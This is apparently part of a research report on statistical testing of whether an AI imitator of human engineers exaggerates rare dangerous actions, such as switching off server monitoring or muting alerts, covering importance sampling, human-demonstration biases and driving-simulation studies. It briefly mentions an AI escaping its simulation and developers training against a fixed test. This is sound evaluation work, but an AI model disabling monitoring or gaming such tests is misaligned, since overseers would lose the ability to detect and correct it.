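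The cap is harmless. A reweighted penalty equals the policy's average penalty times g*(x)/g(x), and this ratio is at most a. If the average penalty is no more than b + ε, no single penalty reaches the cap. If the average is higher, the capped penalties still average at least b + ε, so the policy scores −ε or worse. The result assumes that some policy carries no risk. That policy scores at least 0, so the learner never chooses the dangerous policy over it.

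The same constant also bounds the error in estimating M(B). If g(x) ≥ g*(x)/a throughout B, then no weight in B exceeds a·M(B), so the relative error from n samples is at most √(a/n). A 10% error therefore takes at most 100·a samples, however rare B is. For plain sampling, a = 1/M(B), which is 10,000 in the server example.

A small a may be hard to achieve. In the earlier example where the proposal almost never edited the settings file, a is 900 million, so by this measure the proposal is 90,000 times worse than plain sampling. Every diagnostic computed from its weights still looked good, because a compares g with g* and the samples come only from g. The post acknowledges that it may be very hard to find a guess with this "grain of truth" for all policies and all inputs. It also says that the natural distribution of inputs could be hard to know, and that an AI system able to escape its simulation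 would make the harmless trial phase impossible.

Choosing where to look helps less with human demonstrations than with samples from M, because even a perfect guess about the contexts doesn't make B any more common within them.

In the comments on *Online Learning 2*, someone who appears to be Christiano objected that repeatedly testing each policy on inputs from g is simpler and gives much the same result. He suspected that the number of trials would then grow in proportion to a, not its square. In the easiest case, where a dangerous input always leads to a catastrophe, at least 1/a of the draws from g would reveal a dangerous policy. By the rule of three, about 3·a trials without a catastrophe would then rule out a dangerous policy with 95% confidence, or 30 trials if a is 10. Taylor replied that the square was almost certainly unnecessary, but that her method still differs because it trades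 catastrophes off against reward instead of insisting on none. A tester who only wants to know whether M ever does B can use the simpler procedure, which requires the same assumption about g.

Later work hasn't removed the need for it. *Online Learning 3*, the sequel, lets an adversary choose the inputs and makes the learner decide when to check for catastrophes. The learner's shortfall in reward and its number of checks both grow more slowly than time, but it must start with overestimates of how often to check, and their sum can be too high by at most a constant factor. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies a learner that has no mentor to ask about irreparable mistakes and can abstain instead.

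### Keeping a share of ordinary samples

There is one way to guarantee some value of a without knowing anything about g*. A defensive mixture draws a fixed share λ of the samples from the natural distribution and the rest from a chosen proposal g₀:

g(x) = λ·M(x) + (1 − λ)·g₀(x).

Since g(x) is never below λ·M(x), no weight M(x)/g(x) can exceed 1/λ. With λ = 10%, the largest possible weight is 10, and *a* is at most ten times its value under plain sampling. The guarantee therefore depends on how rare B is, a dependence that Taylor's assumption was meant to avoid.

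Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, offered the technique in response to Bratley, Fox and Schrage, who had called importance sampling risky in problems with many variables because nobody could guard against a badly chosen proposal. He generally uses a λ between 0.1 and 0.5, and a larger one when the proposal is doubtful or the same samples are used to estimate several quantities.

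In his simplest test, the target is a standard normal variable, and the proposal shifts it by 2.326 to make large values common. He used 40 draws to estimate the chance of exceeding 2.326, which is 1%, and the variable's average. The table gives the mean squared error over 2,000 repetitions, divided by plain sampling's error.

| Share of ordinary draws | Error for the 1% event | Error for the average |
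|---|---|---|
| 100% (plain sampling) | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 0.030 | 3.8 |
| None | 0.027 | about 660 |

A 10% share makes the estimate of the rare event only slightly worse, and it prevents a disaster for the average. (The 660 is itself too low. The exact figure is 1,433, and even 2,000 repetitions missed most of the extreme weights responsible for it.)

A defensive share stops a mixture from doing much worse than plain sampling, but the mixture can still do much worse than the best proposal in it. Owen and Zhou solved this problem in 2000, and *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (He and Owen, 2014) extends their method. The probabilities under each proposal add up to 1, and the tester can estimate that total from the same samples. When the estimate is above or below 1, a regression shows how much to correct the estimate of M(B). With the best correction,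 the variance is never higher than if the tester had kept only the samples from the best proposal, whichever that is.

This makes it safe to try several proposals at once. With five proposals in equal shares, the variance is at most five times what the best would give alone. He and Owen also show how to shift the shares towards the useful proposals after a pilot sample. Taking at least 10 of 1,000 samples from each of the five would raise the variance by no more than about 4% over that of the best mixture. A tester could include one proposal that favours stopping the monitoring service, another that favours editing the settings file, and others for less likely routes, but only the ordinary share covers a route that nobody thought of.

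That share can be large enough when the samples come from M. In the example with the missing route, a 10% share reduces the weight of a settings-file edit from 90,000 to 10. With 1,000 samples, 100 would be ordinary, and there would still be less than a 1% chance that any of those contained such an edit. With a million samples, the 100,000 ordinary ones would contain about nine such edits, and the estimate would be roughly right.

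With human demonstrations, the ordinary share is usually too small to put a tight limit on H(B). Suppose a tester collects 1,000 demonstrations, giving engineers complaints about false alarms in 900 of them and drawing the other 100 from the natural mix of requests. No case of B appears among the 100. By the rule of three, the chance that an engineer does B in response to an ordinary request is at most about 3%. The other 900 demonstrations provide no evidence about the kinds of request they skipped, so those requests could contribute up to 3% to H(B), or 300 times M(B). Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would take 300,000 demonstrations in total if the ordinary share stayed at 10%.

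A single case of B outside the complaints would have a weight of 10 and raise the estimate of H(B) by 1 percentage point, which is a hundred times M(B). The cap on the weights keeps that jump from being larger, but it can't make up for the missing demonstrations.

In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) use the data to decide how far to trust the guide. They first collect every label in a burn-in period and use these labels to learn where the model's predictions are wrong. They then choose the blend of guided and uniform sampling with the lowest estimated variance, allowing for errors in what they learned. In a survey about a presidential candidate, guided sampling did much worse than uniform sampling when the burn-in was short, while the blend was never worse than either.

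This won't work for B, because a few hundred demonstrations will normally contain no cases to learn from. The tester has to set λ by judgement. The blend that Li and colleagues recommend also multiplies powers of the two sampling rules instead of adding them, so the weights have no fixed upper limit.

### Guides from outside the imitator

A guide with different blind spots from M's can point to contexts that M's samples would miss. The nearest source of such a guide is weaker versions of the same system. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested an agent that drove a simulated car and another that kept a simulated human body standing. For each, they trained a predictor of failure on data from earlier stages of the agent's training, when it failed more often. They then tested the finished agent in situations sampled in proportion to their natural frequency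 times the square root of the predicted failure rate.

The standing agent typically fell once in 110,000 episodes, and the predictor found a fall after about 33. Estimating the failure rate is harder than finding one failure, because the predictor has to cover all the failures. To estimate the rate within a factor of three of its true value 95% of the time, the method took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 for the standing agent, and 750 instead of 11,000 for the driver.

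The method relies on the finished agent failing in ways related to its earlier failures. If the predictor rates a dangerous situation as safe, the estimate will often be too low. Uesato and colleagues reduce this risk for the standing agent by using a predictor that predicts higher failure rates for situations unlike those in its training data. They also suggest running plain sampling alongside, which at worst doubles the work, and using its estimate if it finds several failures. A tester could use early versions of M in the same way, but they would be a poor guide to an error that appeared late in training.

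The model that chooses where to look can also be trained separately from the model under test. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) gave a second language model a few randomly chosen labelled examples and didn't update it after that. They then favoured the test items on which the two models disagreed most. On text classification, this reduced the estimation error by 32% on average, and the second model could be a tenth of the size of the model under test.

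The method failed when a 70-billion-parameter model checked another of the same size on movie reviews, and Berrada and colleagues traced the failure to wrong labels in the dataset. Presumably both models were confident in the correct answers for those reviews, so the method seldom picked them, and each one it did pick had a large loss and a large weight. An engineer who submitted the wrong file as a demonstration could cause the same problem.

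For an imitator, the tester would compare M(B|s) with a second imitator's probability of B and favour the contexts where they differ most. This can reveal cases M misses as well as cases it exaggerates, but only if the two models make different mistakes. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models from different companies with no publicly known connection agreed on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

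Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At that correlation, averaging the three models' forecasts reduces random error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones.

When models share errors, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, but their disagreement can still help show a tester where to look. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. These figures imply that when the best model erred, some other model disagreed with it at least 83%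 of the time. A tester who sent every disputed question to a person would have caught those errors. But exam mistakes are common, and models trained on the same text may well share an exaggeration as rare as B.

Human red teams think of things that no model in the comparison produces. Someone who knows the servers might suggest muting the alerts, which adds an event to the list, or might suggest an unusual kind of outage, which adds a context. But nobody can compute the probability that a person would think of a given example, so red-team examples have no importance weights. The tester can turn them into a proposal by finding similar requests in the log and sampling those with known probabilities. If the log contains nothing similar, the tester learns from the example that M can fail, but not how often it will.

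### Fixing the plan and keeping the data separate

A good guide stops being useful if the imitator's developer can train against it. Uesato and colleagues retested agents in the situations where they had failed during training. One of the standing agents passed every time, although it still fell in other situations. A developer who knows which requests a tester will use could produce the same result with M, deliberately or not. The developer should therefore freeze M first. The tester can then write down the events, the sampling probabilities, the ordinary share and the number of demonstrations, and then draw the requests at random.

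The demonstrations that shape the plan must also stay out of the final count, like the tuning samples in the cross-entropy method. In a made-up example, M correctly predicts that engineers do B in 1 request in 100 for each of ten kinds of request. A tester collects 100 pilot demonstrations of each kind. There is a 99% chance that at least one kind has no pilot demonstrations of B, and the tester picks that kind for further testing. Rejecting M at the 5% level takes 299 demonstrations without B. If the tester counts the 100 from the pilot and collects only 199 more, the chance of wrongly rejecting M is about 13%.

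With 299 fresh demonstrations it is 5%, as intended. A tester who chooses the contexts by sampling from M or a second model needs no pilot, so every demonstration can go towards the final count.

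## Do people act as usual in situations chosen by a sampling scheme?

A tester who draws contexts from g(s) instead of d(s) can correct for the change because the human probability H(a|s) cancels out of the importance weight. It cancels only if people respond to a context in the same way however often they meet it. Write H_g(a|s) for the chance that someone takes action a in context s while working through contexts drawn from g. The stability assumption is

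H_g(a|s) = H(a|s) for every context s and action a.

If the assumption fails, the correct weight is

(d(s)/g(s)) · (H(a|s)/H_g(a|s)),

and the tester can't compute the second factor without already knowing how people behave at the natural rate. A language model that starts afresh with each prompt satisfies the assumption automatically. People remember what they have just seen, and form expectations from it.

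### The prevalence effect

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching pictures for a target miss it more often when it rarely appears, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) write in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that making the target rarer, without changing anything else, can raise the share of missed targets from 10% to between 30% and 40%.

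Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancers at about 1% of cases. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory, where half the cases were cancers, and missed far fewer of them. In *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (2022), Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe showed people dashcam clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard.

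| Task | Targets when rare | Targets when common | Missed when rare | Missed when common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | about 1% | 50% | 30% | 12% |
| Road hazards, told after each clip if right | 4% | 50% | 39.7% | 18.2% |
| Road hazards, not told | 4% | 50% | 26.6% | 23.6% |
| Road hazards, told | 1% | 10% | 56.9% | 36.6% |

The mammogram study also changed the setting, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. The road study kept the setting the same, and warning people about the low prevalence effect made no significant difference. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* found that people were less likely to report hazards at every level of danger when hazards were rare.

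For a tester, the false alarms in the road study matter even more than the misses. Saying "hazard" about a harmless clip is a rare action in an ordinary context. People did it 1.4% of the time when hazards were rare and 8.6% of the time when they were common, so the other clips in the session raised the probability of a rare action about sixfold.

The cleanest evidence comes from a field experiment on medical labelling. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, had 290 users of a labelling app look for cancerous blood cells. Some images had known answers, and the app told users whether they had labelled these correctly. The researchers randomly assigned users to groups in which either 20% or 50% of these feedback images showed cancer. The other images were unlabelled and came from the same set for every group, and 20%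 of them showed cancer. Individuals who saw cancer in 20% of the feedback images missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells among the unlabelled images. Those who saw it in 50% missed fewer and raised more false alarms.

Asking more people doesn't necessarily help, because their judgments all shift in the same direction. In laboratory data that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students missed 51.1% of cancerous cells when only 10% of images showed one, and majority votes of seven students missed even more. The students got no feedback during the main task, but they knew in advance what percentage of images showed a cancerous cell.

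Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before saying "yes", but their ability to tell targets from other things didn't reliably change. Feedback after every answer made the shift larger. Small studies reported the most extreme shifts, so the average is probably somewhat inflated. In some classification tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and widen their definition of a category as examples of it become rare. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention.

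So a tester can't even assume the direction of the shift. Few of these experiments used targets rarer than 1%. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

All these people were judging pictures, not writing maintenance plans. But an engineer who gets a complaint about false alarms must first judge whether the alarms are false, which is a similar task.

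### A doubled rate that no weight corrects

Suppose engineers mute the alert in response to 2% of complaints about false alarms, and never mute alerts otherwise. Complaints are 1% of requests, so the true rate of muting is 0.01 × 0.02, or 2 in 10,000 requests. The tester makes half of the requests complaints. After a morning of these, the engineers come to expect that alarms are false, and they mute the alert in response to 4% of complaints instead.

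Of 1,000 demonstrations, 500 are complaints, and 20 of those end in muting. Each complaint has the correct weight for its context, 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The estimate is 20 × 0.02/1,000, or 4 in 10,000, which is twice the truth. The weights still average 1, and collecting more demonstrations only makes the wrong estimate more precise. Correcting it would take a weight of 0.01 for each muted alert, and finding that weight requires knowing that engineers normally mute the alert in 2% of complaints.

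An imitator that muted alerts in 4% of complaints, double the human rate, would now look perfect. The opposite error is also possible. Suppose engineers normally switch off the monitoring in 1 complaint in 101, as M predicts, but grow wary and do so half as often when they see nothing except complaints. The test with 302 demonstrations would then reject this correct imitator 22% of the time instead of 5%.

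Such shifts affect the detection of large exaggerations much less. In the server example, engineers switch off the monitoring in at most 1 complaint in 100,000. Even if the test doubled that rate, the 302 demonstrations would include no such case 99.4% of the time, and the tester would still reject M. The stability assumption matters most when a tester wants to certify that M is within about a factor of two of people.

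### Having people finish what somebody else began

It seems splitting could make rare human actions common without anyone being told what to do. Engineers would continue the half-written plans that had come closest to B. No source reports trying this with people, so what follows is a derivation.

Sampling in stages could greatly reduce the work needed from demonstrators. If H(B) is 1 in 10 million and seven thresholds divide it into factors of one tenth, 1,000 continuations per stage would give a relative error of about 25%. That requires 7,000 partial demonstrations, whereas reaching the same error with complete demonstrations would require about 160 million.

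But a person's saved state would have to include what she remembers and what she was trying to do. Suppose that 1 engineer in 100 distrusts the monitoring. She begins half of her plans by looking up how to stop it, and in half of those she goes on to stop it. Her colleagues never do either. The true rate is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 400. Now suppose a tester saves these openings, which occur in 1 plan in 200, and gives them to engineers picked at random. Only 1 in 200 of the continuations will stop the monitoring. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of 1 in 40,000, which is a hundred times too low because most of the engineers continuing the plans don't share the first engineer's distrust. The estimate could instead be too high if colleagues assume that whoever started the plan had a good reason and carry on with it.

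Giving the plan back to its author avoids this problem. But splitting saves effort only if each opening gets several continuations, and the author will remember the first continuation when producing the second.

It would be quicker to have the imitator write the openings. If x stands for an opening, the result would then estimate

sum over x of M(x)·H(B|x),

which contains M's probabilities for the openings where it should have people's. If M exaggerates how often plans start badly, the estimate will too. And some openings are ones that no person would have produced. H(B|x) then has no natural meaning, since people never face x in the course of their own work. An engineer might delete it, repair it, or carry on because she takes it to be what the tester wants.

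Such continuations can still help to locate an error. Suppose M starts 1 plan in 100 by opening the alert settings, and 1 in 100 of those plans goes on to disable all alerts. If 300 engineers continue these openings and none disables the alerts, M's probability for the second step is probably too high, at least as a prediction of how people continue M's text.

Before relying on splitting, a tester could check how much interrupting people affects their work. Each engineer whose plan reaches an early threshold would be randomly assigned to finish it at once, to finish it the next day, or to swap it for a colleague's. A difference between the first two groups would show the effect of interruption, and a difference between the last two would show the effect of changing authors. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 10% to 5% in the share of plans reaching the next threshold, at the usual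 5% significance level, the tester would need about 435 plans per group. A drop from 10% to 8% would require about 3,200. Small biases matter because they multiply across stages. If the share were 8% instead of 10% in each of seven stages, the final estimate would be almost five times too low.

### Markov chain Monte Carlo with People

Adaptive sampling from human choices works in one well-established form, Markov chain Monte Carlo with People, which Sanborn and Griffiths introduced in 2007 to find out what people have in mind when they think of a category. *Gibbs Sampling with People* (2020) describes the procedure. A person sees the current item x and a randomly proposed alternative x′, and chooses the one that fits the category better. The chosen item becomes the current item, and the process repeats.

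Let p(x) be how probable the person finds x as a member of the category. The method assumes that people choose x′ with probability

p(x′)/(p(x) + p(x′)).

An alternative nine times as probable as the current item is therefore chosen 90% of the time. If proposals from x to x′ are as likely as proposals from x′ to x, a chain that visits each item in proportion to p moves between the two equally often in each direction, because p(x)·p(x′)/(p(x) + p(x′)) is unchanged when x and x′ are swapped. In the long run, the items the chain visits are samples from p, and nobody has to state a probability. The procedure also works on models. *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2024) had GPT-4 choose which of two colours better matched an object.

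The mathematics again depends on a stable choice rule. *Quantifying Human Priors over Social and Navigation Networks* (2024) assumes a time-homogeneous chain, in which the rule is the same at the hundredth question as at the first. People also follow such rules only roughly. In *Metropolis-Hastings algorithm in joint-attention naming game* (2023), people's decisions to accept a partner's suggestion depended only partly on the probability that a related rule prescribes.

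Rough compliance is good enough for learning what a typical member of a category looks like, but it would ruin an estimate of how probable a rare action is. Suppose one plan is a million times less probable than another, and the engineer choosing between them clicks the wrong one 1% of the time. A chain that alternates between the two would spend about 1% of its time on the rare plan, making it seem 10,000 times more common than it is. Even without mistakes, the chain would visit a one-in-a-million plan only once in a million steps, so the method doesn't make rare events easier to see. The method also samples judgements about which plan is more typical, and people may act differently from how they judge.

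### Saying and doing

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) found that people's real moral choices can differ sharply from their hypothetical ones. People were more likely to harm someone for money when the choice was real, according to a summary by the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit (2012). Giving them more detail about the hypothetical situation brought their answers closer to their behaviour.

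*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, a 2018 study by Dries Bostyn and colleagues, had people decide whether to give one mouse an electric shock or let five others receive it. The shock was fake, but they didn't know that. Their answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did, and people were twice as likely to spare the single mouse when the dilemma was hypothetical. In both studies, people did the harmful act more often in reality. If that held for engineers, asking them what they would do would underestimate H(B) and overestimate M's exaggeration.

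Simulations are closer to real work, but may be least realistic in an emergency. Gemonet, Bougard and colleagues (2021), in *Car drivers coping with hazardous events in real versus simulated situations*, had 28 people drive a real car around a track and then, some weeks later, a simulator. Another 13 used only the simulator. When drivers were holding a steady speed, their speed and heart rate were much the same in both. When a metre-wide gym ball rolled across the road, which happened twice during each drive, drivers braked 20% more often in the simulator, but their heart rates jumped only in the real car. A practice server might likewise show how an engineer does routine maintenance but be a poor guide to how they behave when customers are losing data.

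### Keeping the test close to ordinary work

Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the prevalence effect, but most would not suit a tester. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven in 2007, and that only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved detection, though they also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that scattering known targets through the task helped somewhat, but mostly with targets of the same kind. These methods make people better at finding rare things, whereas a tester wants to know what people normally do, including what they normally miss. Making an engineer unusually alert would therefore also bias the sample.

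Hiding the chosen cases among ordinary ones is more promising, and none of the radiologists in the mammogram study reported recognizing a planted case. But ordinary requests take time too. The table shows how many requests engineers would have to handle, at ten minutes each, to include the 302 complaints needed to refute M.

| Share of requests that are complaints | Requests in total | Hours |
|---|---|---|
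| 1% (natural) | 30,200 | 5,033 |
| 2% | 15,100 | 2,517 |
| 10% | 3,020 | 503 |
| 50% | 604 | 101 |
| 100% | 302 | 50 |

At a 10% share, the test still takes a tenth of the effort it would take at the natural rate, and complaints no longer take up most of anyone's day. If the ordinary requests are work that engineers have to do anyway, the tester can use a lower share and wait longer, as Evans and colleagues did. The tester must also make sure that nobody carries out the plans from planted requests on a live server.

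Giving each person few trials limits how much they can learn from the test. Gemonet's drivers braked harder the second time they met the ball, so a single surprise was enough to change their behaviour. In the session with frequent hazards, Kosovicheva and colleagues found a low miss rate that was nearly the same in the first 40 clips as over the whole session. Since people had also practised on frequent hazards and knew to expect more, this doesn't show how quickly the miss rate changes, but it suggests that "few" should mean three or four complaints per engineer rather than forty. The tester should also avoid telling engineers how common complaints will be, or whether each plan was right or wrong, unless they would normally get that feedback on their plans at work.

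A control group given requests in their natural proportions would test the stability assumption directly. For labelling, Epping and colleagues similarly recommend a monitoring set with the natural share of targets, separate from the images used for feedback. When the context is rare, the control group has to be large. Detecting the doubling in the muting example, from 2% to 4%, takes about 1,140 complaints in each group. At the natural 1% share, the control group would have to handle 114,000 requests to receive that many complaints. That is nearly four times as many requests as the direct comparison, which concentrating the demonstrations was meant to avoid.

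A smaller experiment compares engineers who see 10% complaints with engineers who see 50%, measuring how often they do something common, such as checking the server before replying. Detecting a change from 30% to 40% would take about 360 complaints per group, or 3,600 requests for the first group and 720 for the second. If the two groups differ, the mix of requests affects behaviour, and the tester should lower the share of complaints. If they don't, the rate of B could still differ between them, because B is too rare to compare in groups of this size.

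## What have safety tests built on models of human drivers shown?

Cameras and sensors already record millions of miles of ordinary traffic, so driving researchers seldom have to stage situations for people. They use the recordings to build imitators of human drivers, then test a self-driving car among these imitators on a simulated road. Crashes are rare even in simulation, so they use importance sampling to estimate how often the car would crash. Police also keep records of real crashes, which makes driving one of the few fields where researchers can compare an imitator's rare events with those of real people.

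### Finding crashes in simulated traffic

Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, studied what happens when a human driver cuts in front of an automated car. Instrumented cars in Ann Arbor, Michigan, had recorded 403,581 lane changes, and the gap between the cars was closing in about 174,000 of them. The researchers described each of these by the speed of the car cutting in, the gap, and the time to collision (how long until the cars touch if neither changes speed). They fitted probability distributions to these values and drew simulated lane changes from them. The automated car was also simulated, with cruise control and an emergency braking system that imitated a 2011 Volvo's.

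The cross-entropy method then searched for a proposal with more dangerous lane changes. The table shows how many miles it took to estimate each event's probability to within 20%, with 80% confidence. A conflict means, roughly, that the automated car comes within 30 feet of the other car's rear bumper.

| Event | Miles of ordinary driving | Miles with importance sampling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
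| Conflict | 45,300 | 16.4 | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million | 4,020 | 11,700 |
| Moderate or worse injury | 47.0 million | 2,530 | 18,600 |

Zhao and colleagues calculated the miles in the second column by simulating lane changes without importance sampling and multiplying the number they needed by 7.64, the average number of miles between such lane changes in the recordings. Most of the reduction in miles for conflicts comes from leaving out the driving between lane changes. Importance sampling reduced the number of simulated lane changes from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. The remaining factor of about 170 arises because each simulated lane change covers only about 70 metres.

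The estimate for conflicts agreed with plain simulation from the same curves. Zhao and colleagues didn't compare the curves with recorded crashes, and their own recordings probably contained no lane-change crashes. The cars had covered 1.33 million miles, in which American drivers would average two or three police-reported crashes, and at most about a tenth of reported crashes involve lane changes. The crash estimate therefore assumes that curves fitted to safe lane changes also describe those that end in a crash.

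In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) replaced the fitted curves with imitation learning. They trained several neural networks on videos of highway traffic, while a second network was trained to distinguish their driving from the real driving. They then summarized the trained networks as a normal distribution over 404 network weights, so that each draw gives a slightly different style of driving. Five imitated drivers shared two kilometres of a simulated California highway with the car under test. The rare event was a time to collision below a small threshold.

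The cross-entropy search changed the drivers' weights, starting positions and speeds. Under the resulting proposal distribution, other cars boxed in the tested car, and the cars behind it drove 20% faster. This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling from the same imitated drivers. O'Kelly and colleagues also report a speed-up of 10 to 300 times per processor over real-world testing, but part of that comes from running the simulator faster than real time.

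The next table gives their estimates for a car that steers by lidar (laser ranging), in events per million runs, with standard errors.

| Threshold | Plain sampling, 1.3 million runs | Importance sampling, 100,000 runs | Plain sampling, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 20 ± 14 |
| 0.15 | 81 ± 8 | 66 ± 15 | 100 ± 32 |
| 0.19 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,320 ± 115 |
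| 0.20 | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,850 ± 136 |

For the rarest event, importance sampling was about as precise as plain sampling with 2.5 times as many runs, and for the most common event it was no more precise. This comparison leaves out the 500,000 runs used in the search. If the researchers had spent all 600,000 runs on plain sampling, the standard error in the first row would have been about 5 instead of 8.9. However, they were using this car to tune the method, and they got better results with a second car that steers by camera. A search of 20,000 runs was enough for that car, and the standard error for the rarest event was 18 per million, compared with 46 for plain sampling with the same 50,000 final runs.

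Importance weights become unstable when there are hundreds of settings to change, so O'Kelly and colleagues had to keep the search close to the original drivers. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, avoid this problem by having nearly all their simulated drivers behave normally nearly all the time. At selected moments, they raise the probability that the driver who poses the greatest danger makes a hazardous move, and only those moves affect the importance weight. They justify this by noting that most crashes involve few vehicles and are over quickly.

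Feng and colleagues report that adding hazardous moves to simulated traffic sped up testing by "multiple orders of magnitude" for the same accuracy. A 2023 paper in *Nature* developed the approach with dense reinforcement learning, which *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) also uses.

In the underlying model of human driving, each simulated driver picks one of 33 actions every second (a lane change to either side or one of 31 accelerations), choosing each action as often as real drivers did in similar situations. The hardest braking available is 4 metres per second squared, whereas the emergency brake in Zhao and colleagues' model reached 10, so a simulated driver never slams on the brakes. Importance sampling can't make up for this, because it can only reweight actions that the driver model gives some probability.

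Feng and colleagues compared the speeds and spacing in their simulated traffic with recordings and found a close match. But the comparison covered only about 20,000 simulated kilometres, while American drivers average about 850,000 kilometres per police-reported crash.

### Do the simulated drivers crash as often as people?

Researchers built most driver models to study traffic flow. In *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2021) warn that such models can significantly bias safety tests, because nobody made sure the models produce each behaviour as often as people do.

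*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) compared simulated crashes with real ones at a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor. Roadside sensors tracked the vehicles, and police reports described the crashes from 2016 to 2020. The imitator is a transformer that predicts how all the vehicles will move next. It reproduced ordinary driving well, but its simulated vehicles crashed far too often. The researchers attribute this to the training data, which contained hardly any dangerous situations.

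They corrected the imitator with a filter. Whenever its next step would cause a collision, the simulator lets the collision happen with probability p. Otherwise, a second network steers the vehicles apart. To find p, the researchers started with a guess, ran the simulation, and repeatedly applied the rule

new p = old p × (recorded crash rate / simulated crash rate).

They then gave each crash type its own probability so that the mix of rear-end, sideswipe and other crashes would also match the records.

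The corrected simulator had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, and the real roundabout had 1.21. The researchers adjusted p until these rates agreed, so the agreement doesn't test the simulator. The simulated distributions were also close to the recorded ones for crash severity, the distances between vehicles in near misses, and the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another entering it. This is better evidence, because the researchers didn't use those quantities to adjust p.

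If an imitator exaggerates an event B by a factor r, p should be roughly 1/r. The server company could use the same filter on its imitator, letting through one in a thousand of the plans that switch off the monitoring. But the company would already have to know H(B) to set p, and the filter would correct only the kinds of event that someone had counted.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, wanted realistic crash rates without a correction afterwards. Their network predicts the average and the standard deviation of a vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead. The actual acceleration then differs from the average by some number of standard deviations. Many models assume that these deviations follow a normal distribution, which makes large ones extremely rare. Chen and colleagues instead use

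P(deviation larger than x) = (1 + x/a)^(1/k),

where a is positive and k is negative. This probability falls much more slowly as x grows.

They tested both versions on simulated highway traffic that started from recordings of German drivers. The version with the normal distribution produced no crashes in 35.3 million miles, while the real rate of about 2 per million miles would have produced around 71. The version with the new formula produced 3.1 crashes per million miles, which was not statistically significantly different from the real rate.

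The second result is weaker than it looks. Judging by the reported test statistic, the rate of 3.1 crashes per million miles is based on only about four crashes in 1.3 million simulated miles, which is compatible with a rate anywhere between about 1 and 8 per million. The evidence that the normal distribution fails is much stronger.

The study also illustrates that average fit is a poor guide to how well a model predicts rare behaviour. Averaged over all the study's datasets, the KL divergence from the recorded deviations was 0.42 for the normal distribution and 0.20 for the new formula, a modest difference. But deviations of more than five standard deviations were on average about 71,000 times as common as the normal distribution predicted, while the new formula predicted their frequency almost correctly.

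The shape of the distribution doesn't explain all of that gap. In one dataset of automated vehicles, the fitted formula puts about 21% of deviations beyond five standard deviations. No distribution can have more than 4% of its values that far from its average, so the network's predicted standard deviations must have been much too small.

Yan, Zou and colleagues' imitator also drew its movements from normal distributions, but it crashed far too often, whereas the version of Chen and colleagues' imitator that used normal distributions never crashed. The two studies used different roads and networks, so a tester can't tell from the type of distribution alone whether an imitator will crash too often or too rarely.

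### Training a model on extreme actions

In *On Learning the Tail Quantiles of Driving Behavior Distributions*, Tee, De Candido and colleagues (2023) trained models to directly predict extremes in how hard a driver following another car might accelerate or brake next. They noted that earlier papers on realistic traffic simulators had not explicitly checked such extremes.

For each quantile level α, they trained a separate network with the quantile loss. If the driver's acceleration is a and the prediction is â, then

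loss = α·(a − â) if a is above â, and (1 − α)·(â − a) otherwise.

At α = 0.99, a prediction that is too low is penalized 99 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so the best prediction is the acceleration that drivers exceed only 1% of the time.

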